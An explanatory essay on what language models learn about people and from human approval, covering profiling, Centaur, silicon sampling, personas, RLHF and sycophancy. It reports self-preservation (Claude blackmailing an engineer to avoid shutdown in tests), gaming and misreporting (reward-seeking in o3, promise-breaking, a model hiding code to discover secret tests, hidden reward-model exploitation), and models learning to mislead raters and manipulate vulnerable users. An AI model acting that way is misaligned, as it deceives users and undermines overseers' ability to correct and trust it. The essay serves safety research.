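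These figures measure how often the models agreed with the researchers, who did not ask the writers whether the guesses were right. Staab and colleagues also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details. They kept only the attributes they were fairly certain of, on average two of the eight per profile, so a model would do worse on an ordinary person's posts. More worryingly, accuracy rose with model size. Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion, so better general models also seem to be better at profiling people.

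In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Claude Opus 5.5 then read each transcript and filled in a personality questionnaire as it predicted that person would. Its scores differed from people's own by an average of 0.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. With only demographic details, the error was 0.65, the same as giving everyone the average score. People who took the test again two weeks later differed from their own first scores by 0.30. The interview therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap between the error from demographics alone and the difference between people's own two scores.

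### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Language models pick up this knowledge of people as a by-product, but Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a model specifically to predict human decisions (*Centaur*, 2024; published in Nature in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including every choice each participant made. In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. The dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10.7 million choices.

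Binz and colleagues made Centaur by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for one pass over this data. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. They counted the loss only on the participants' choices, so the model learned to predict decisions rather than instructions.

The table shows the loss on people and experiments that were not in the training data:

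| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Same task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | Not tested |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a new participant made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat those models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

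Without the extra training (second column), Llama predicted people's choices nearly as well as models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. It was given each participant's earlier choices, which helps a lot, but it had evidently learned much of what it needed from ordinary text.

The altered tasks were less new than they sound. The carpet story has the same structure as the spaceship story, and Psych-101 includes experiments with more than three options. Logical reasoning was a new subject, but Centaur typically gave the person's answer a probability of only 19% there, up from 15% for Llama.

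### Does Centaur behave like a person?

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like that person from start to finish. Suppose one slot machine pays more often for 50 rounds and then the other does. A typical person might choose the first machine for 55 rounds and the second for the remaining 45. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but if it is used to generate every choice after the first, it never switches machines.

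Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran this kind of test on Centaur. It predicted people's choices in the switching task better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less well after the switch, and in some runs it never adapted. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, requires players to discover a sorting rule that later changes without warning. Centaur made far more errors on it than people do.

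The two groups disagree about one task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play it alone, and reported that it explored about as much as people and earned similar rewards. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of choices left had no such effect on Centaur. They measured how often it picked the better slot machine, while Binz and colleagues estimated how much it valued information, which may explain part of the disagreement.

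Other critics object that even perfect predictions would not explain how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it includes no proposed mechanism and could probably fit any data with regular patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same choices in quite different ways.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur against data other than people's choices. Its uncertainty predicted people's response times better than the specialised models did, and its internal representations predicted brain activity better than Llama's. Neither result shows that Centaur works like a mind, since many different systems could be uncertain about the same decisions.

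The more modest claim, that such a model can guide the development of theories, holds up better. If Centaur predicts a choice that the best theory gets wrong, people's behaviour contains a pattern that the theory lacks. But psychologists may not need an opaque model for the final theory. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) cites a method in which a language model writes psychological theories as short, readable programs, which predicted behaviour at least as well as Centaur.

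### Can a model stand in for survey respondents?

Since 2023, researchers and companies have been using language models to answer surveys in place of people, often by describing a person's age, sex, race and politics in the prompt. Park and colleagues tested how well this works for individuals, using 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes:

| Source of the answers | Share that matched the person's own |
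|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude, given demographic details | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Conventional classifier trained on other participants | 72.6% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details hardly improved on predicting the same answer for everyone. The interviews helped much more, partly because Claude could draw conclusions from them, such as that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A random fifth of each interview still gave 67.1%, so a few facts provided most of the benefit.

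*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) recounts that the first version of this study became well known for a "normalised accuracy" of 85%. This is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. In the newer version, always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on this measure, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds.

Simulations that predict individuals' answers accurately can still misrepresent the group. When the simulations were given people's interview and survey answers, the simulated responses varied 13% less than the real ones. In five psychology experiments, these simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for simulations given only demographic details. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher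 who planned an experiment from the better simulations would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared the combinations of answers given by real and simulated survey respondents. If half the public wants higher taxes and half wants stricter gun laws, a simulation could match both figures even if all its respondents wanted both or neither, leaving out real people who want only one. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore measured how much each real respondent's answers differed from those of the most similar simulated respondent. In the main tests, on two American surveys, all six models did worse than a method that draws each answer independently at random, in proportion to the real totals, and so ignores every connection between people's opinions. The models probably overstate these connections.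 Park and colleagues found that the average correlation between attitudes was 0.12 among real participants and 0.36 among those simulated from demographic details.

Simulations also work better for some groups than for others. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites an earlier study that simulated opinion in Singapore more accurately for young Chinese Christian men than for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. This may be because the training text contains less writing by and about the second group. If a company used such a simulation to find out what a neglected group wants, the answers could be least accurate for that group.

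The more successful uses require less accuracy about individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about new personal-care products. The simulated customers ranked the products about 90% as reliably as a second survey of real people would have. A company choosing which of ten toothpaste ideas to test first can tolerate many errors about individuals, as long as the order is roughly right.

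### When the usual answer is wrong

Learning which text is common also causes errors. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gave models tasks where how common the answer is should not matter, such as turning Pig Latin back into English. The models were still more accurate when the correct sentence was more probable. In another of these tests, described in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely series of words, even though the same steps decode both.

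Bayes' rule gives a reason:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose the coded letters favour the correct but odd message by 20 to 1 over a more ordinary sentence. If the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common in text, the model will give it odds of 50 to 1. Favouring common sentences helps with text full of typing errors, where the ordinary reading is usually right, but it fails when the task requires following exact steps to an unusual answer.

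In 2024, McCoy and colleagues, who ran the original tests, found the effect again in OpenAI's reasoning model o1, although o1 did much better overall. The effect presumably matters less for current agents, which can write and run a decoding program whose output doesn't depend on how common the message is.

Some human reasoning errors appeared in early language models but mostly disappeared in later ones. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In 2023, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski found that GPT-3 often gave intuitive wrong answers like this one, while ChatGPT mostly avoided them.

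By 2026 the difference between models and people was reversed in some tasks. Park and colleagues had participants play five games about sharing and trust for real money. Claude's simulated players came closer to maximising their own earnings than the real players did, and giving Claude the real players' interviews did not narrow the gap. Park and colleagues also trained a different model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' data. Its simulated players were too generous instead of too selfish, and the overall distortion was no smaller. Models that make fewer human mistakes are more useful as assistants but can be worse at simulating people.

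### Characters learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a large range of characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant.

Several odd behaviours fit this account. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Researchers also wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued it by giving the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the model probably learned it from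 text.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of character traits in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers had the model write as a character with a trait, such as cruelty, and as one without it. The difference between the model's average internal states in the two cases gives a direction, and shifting its internal states in that direction while it writes makes it express the trait more strongly. Usable directions had formed after 0.22% of pretraining, and they still worked on the finished chat model. But the direction for humour took much longer and had barely formed by the end of pretraining.

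Post-training therefore works with traits that are already there, which supports the selection account. But it does more than pick a character. In OLMo-3, training on preferences between answers reduced cruelty and flattery, while the preceding stage, which taught the model to imitate good answers, had not. (In other models, human ratings have increased flattery.)

The selection account may also explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code sometimes went on to express a wish to harm people. According to Marks and colleagues, the training made the model more likely to play the kind of character who would sabotage code, and such a character has other bad traits too. Asking for insecure code in the training prompts prevented the problem, presumably because the model was then following instructions.

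Pretraining may affect how far such damage spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of bad responses in an artificial pretraining set and then trained the models to misbehave in one narrow area. Raising the share from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the rate of misbehaviour in other areas on the hardest task, from 7% to 15%, but made little difference on the easiest task.

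Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. A model might also have tendencies that don't belong to any character, and longer reinforcement learning could make these more important.

### Does text about AI change how AI behaves?

If a model looks for a character that fits the label "AI assistant", then what people have written about AI could affect its behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, changing mainly the text about AI. For two of them, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations, such as whether to make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before post-training:

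| Pretraining text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the strongest result, because the improvement carried over to situations that the added documents didn't cover. The difference remained after both models had the same post-training and a prompt asking for helpful and harmless behaviour. The model trained with the added documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this on an existing model.

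The evidence that stories about evil AI do harm is weaker. Adding more of them had no effect in the other situations, and after post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to recognise it. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as the stories. The test also only asked models to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting as an agent.

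Anthropic has looked for the same effect in Claude. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later blamed this behavior on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when it acted as an agent with tools, because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats and offered little guidance for that role. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even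 though the stories were not about blackmail.

This shows that text about AI can improve a model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good examples could help regardless of the original cause. The name could also have had an effect only because safety training had become attached to "Claude".

Kutasov and colleagues got better results by teaching the model reasons. On three related tests, training on about 10,000 examples of the model refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude gave careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas reduced it to about 1%.

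## What do systems learn when human approval is the training signal?

During post-training, developers also train the assistant on people's ratings of its answers. Like a click on a social network, a rating records what someone chose, even if the choice was poor.

### From comparisons to a score

A rater reads two answers to the same question, A and B, and marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a network that reads an answer and gives it a single score, r. Training adjusts the scores until the formula

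P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

fits the raters' choices as well as possible. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. If the rater does choose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

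Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model, instead of a program, to score the language model's answers. A few tens of thousands of human choices can therefore steer training on millions of answers that nobody reads.

Training on human approval works well enough that it became standard. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations and ratings to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

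RLHF can also turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. Suppose that a user believes a myth, and that 60 out of 100 raters prefer an answer that goes along with it to one that corrects it. The reward model learns a difference of ln(60/40), or 0.405. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength β. The best strategy under that penalty multiplies the original odds between the two answers by

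e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

When β is 0.1, the factor is about 58. A model that initially gave the two answers equally often would end up agreeing with the myth 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction. An answer's truth affects training only through its effect on what raters choose.

Too much of this training can make answers worse even by the raters' own standards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then trained language models to please the imitations. The score from the large model followed

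d × (α − γ ln d)

where d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. The score peaks at d = e^(α/γ − 1) and is back at its starting value 2.7 times further out, while the imitation's score is still high. More comparisons and larger reward models helped.

### Agreeing with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Their accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer. When users asked "are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

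To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had used. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer the rater chose, and it raised an answer's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. In the calculation above, even a 56 to 44 split would lead the model to agree 92% of the time.

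Claude 2's reward model had learned the same preference. Across 266 common misconceptions, it scored a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It favored the correction more often when the correction also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher nearly half the time.

Ratings can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of sycophancy increased during it. Pretraining text contains plenty of polite agreement.

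Newer models had the same problem in 2025. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, so training on their ratings would have made the model more sycophantic.

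### Convincing raters who are wrong

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is correct has to judge by how convincing it looks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on such judgments changes a model. People had three to ten minutes to judge either answers to questions about long stories or programs written to solve coding problems. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often people approved wrong ones.

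After RLHF, people approved more of the model's work, but the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs. Without being asked to mislead anyone, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. The time limits make the result less alarming for careful expert review, but developers who need many ratings can't spend an hour checking each answer.

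Training on users' own ratings brings a further risk, because users differ in what they will approve. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. In a simulated therapy chat, one model advised a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

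A model trained on approval can get more reward by targeting susceptible users than by treating everyone the same. Suppose the susceptible 2% approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 50% of the time, while the other 98% approve of harmful encouragement 20% of the time and of honest advice 70% of the time. Average approval is then 69.6% for a model that is honest with everyone, 21.4% for one that encourages everyone, and 70.4% for one that encourages only the susceptible users and is honest with the rest. A developer watching average satisfaction would see the targeting model as an improvement of less than one percentage point over the honest model.

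Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem. Language models simulated the users in their study, so it shows what behavior the reward encourages but not how often that behavior would fool real users.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

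In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automatic tests, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

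Human approval had thus guided both the training and the decision to release. The release check was of little use because it measured nearly the same thing as the training signal.

### Pleasing the grader

A grader can be a person, a program that runs tests, or a model that judges essays. With any of them, the model being trained could learn to produce what the grader rewards instead of doing the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

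Telling the model in a prompt what the grader likes is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test. When they tried something similar with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. They therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training:

1. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and style guides in which OpenAI's grader rewards one way of writing Python code, such as building a list in a single line, while users prefer the alternative, a loop.
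2. One copy of the model under study trains on these documents, about 20 million tokens in all. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks. The measure is how much more often the first copy builds lists in a single line.

The swap matters because a model told only what the grader wants might assume that users want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

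They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The same method works for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

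| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Each set of documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what would earn reward. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before training on any documents, so the first set did not make it less honest. The second set made it keep its promise, although those documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. This shows that its honesty depended on which behavior it predicted would earn reward.

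These versions of o3 were never released, and they come from a single run of a model that is now well over a year old. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though Olmo's training may have been too short or too easy to teach the habit.

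Newer models show signs of related behaviour, however. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 test by METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. This is weaker evidence than cheating, since a model can know it is being graded and still do the work properly.

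### Why more varied training may not help

Earlier experiments with puzzles showed that models trained on few tasks memorise them, while models trained on many learn a general method. When human approval is the training signal, that method could be guessing what the grader wants.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

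As a simplified example, suppose a developer can run 100,000 attempts and a model needs 500 to learn the skill specific to one environment. With 100 environments, each gets 1,000 attempts, so the model can learn every skill. With 10,000 environments, each gets ten, which is too few to learn any of them. But predicting what the grader will check is useful in every environment, so the model can practise it in all 100,000 attempts.

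*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a toy model, reached a similar hypothesis, that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start of training, the more varied the training has to be before it becomes dominant. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. A low starting rate therefore doesn't guarantee safety if developers keep adding environments.

Useful habits, such as reading the request carefully and checking one's work, also increase reward in every environment, so training on varied environments should favour them too. Whether training favours these habits over guessing what the grader would reward probably depends on the graders. If every grader rewarded exactly what the developer wanted, a model that guessed what the grader would reward and one that did good work would score the same. If 5% of graders have a flaw, the guessing model scores higher in those environments,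 and adding more environments with the same share of flaws doesn't remove its advantage.

A developer can stop a medical imaging model from relying on which hospital took an X-ray by adding data from hospitals where the source doesn't predict the disease. But Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training can't separate a competent reward-seeker from a well-intentioned model in this way, because both score well wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

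Exploits can also spread from one task to another. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, exploits behave like general skills, in that models that have learned some find new ones faster and can pass them on to other models through training data.

So far, the effect of task variety is mainly a theoretical prediction. The o3 results compare earlier and later points in one run, so they can't separate the effect of variety from that of more training. The argument doesn't weaken the case for broad pretraining data, since no grader scores the model's outputs in pretraining. But it does weaken the hope that a developer can make a model both more capable and more trustworthy just by adding more kinds of reinforcement learning task.

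### What developers have tried

When a computer can check a model's work, the reward doesn't depend on a rater's taste, though the model can still look for ways around the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Developers still need some form of judgement for most writing and advice.

Written principles make the judgement more explicit. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare pairs of answers using a short list of principles, and used its choices in place of human ratings of harmfulness. The resulting assistant was less evasive than one trained on human ratings, and human raters judged it less harmful. Principles can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the input of Claude 2's reward model, it picked less sycophantic answers. However, the model that applies the principles can make systematic errors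 of its own, and a model trained on its judgements can learn to exploit them.

Better-informed raters are harder to fool. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they could not read. After following a debate between two models that had read the story, people chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid reviewers but also invented some, and people working with it invented fewer than it did alone. Debate and criticism address the weakness that Wen and colleagues exposed, raters' inability to check the answers, but they do less about users who would rather hear something pleasant.

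Williams and colleagues tried to reduce manipulation by using another model to filter manipulative conversations out of the training data, and by mixing in safety training. Both sometimes helped, but at other times the model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that an exploit is allowed, so that using it doesn't count as defying them. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can have undesirable effects elsewhere.

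### Can these failures be corrected?

Sycophancy, at least, seems to decrease when developers train against it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI scored conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. In tests designed to provoke it, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. OpenAI also found that sycophancy fell by about 70% in real conversations, which is more convincing because a model could do well on a test by recognising that it is a test.

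Good behaviour may also generalise, as exploits do. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. The model cheated and deceived less. It also did better on dozens of tests, including some outside those fields, and those gains held up when users tried to undo them, though the researchers have yet to isolate why.

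Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment in *Beneficial Trait RL*, using open models and their own training data. It worked on GPT-OSS-20B after only 100 training steps, or about 51,000 attempts. The gains were much weaker on two newer models, which may have had less room to improve or needed better data than the researchers could generate. The method therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's private data, but it may not be equally useful for all models.

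*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the version of the o3 study on OpenAI's blog, contains the main objection to all this evidence, which is that training against bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model that this particular grader penalises it. The late version of o3 would have looked honest to anyone who tested it after convincing it that honesty earned reward. Less sycophancy in ordinary conversations still benefits users, whatever the reason, but the reason matters a great deal when a model acts where nobody can check the result.

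Developers can test for the reason to some extent. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model that had been trained to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so. It would, for example, add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Three teams worked out the hidden goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a replica for others to practise on. However, the teams knew to look for something, and developers would have no such warning if a model picked up a goal like this by accident.
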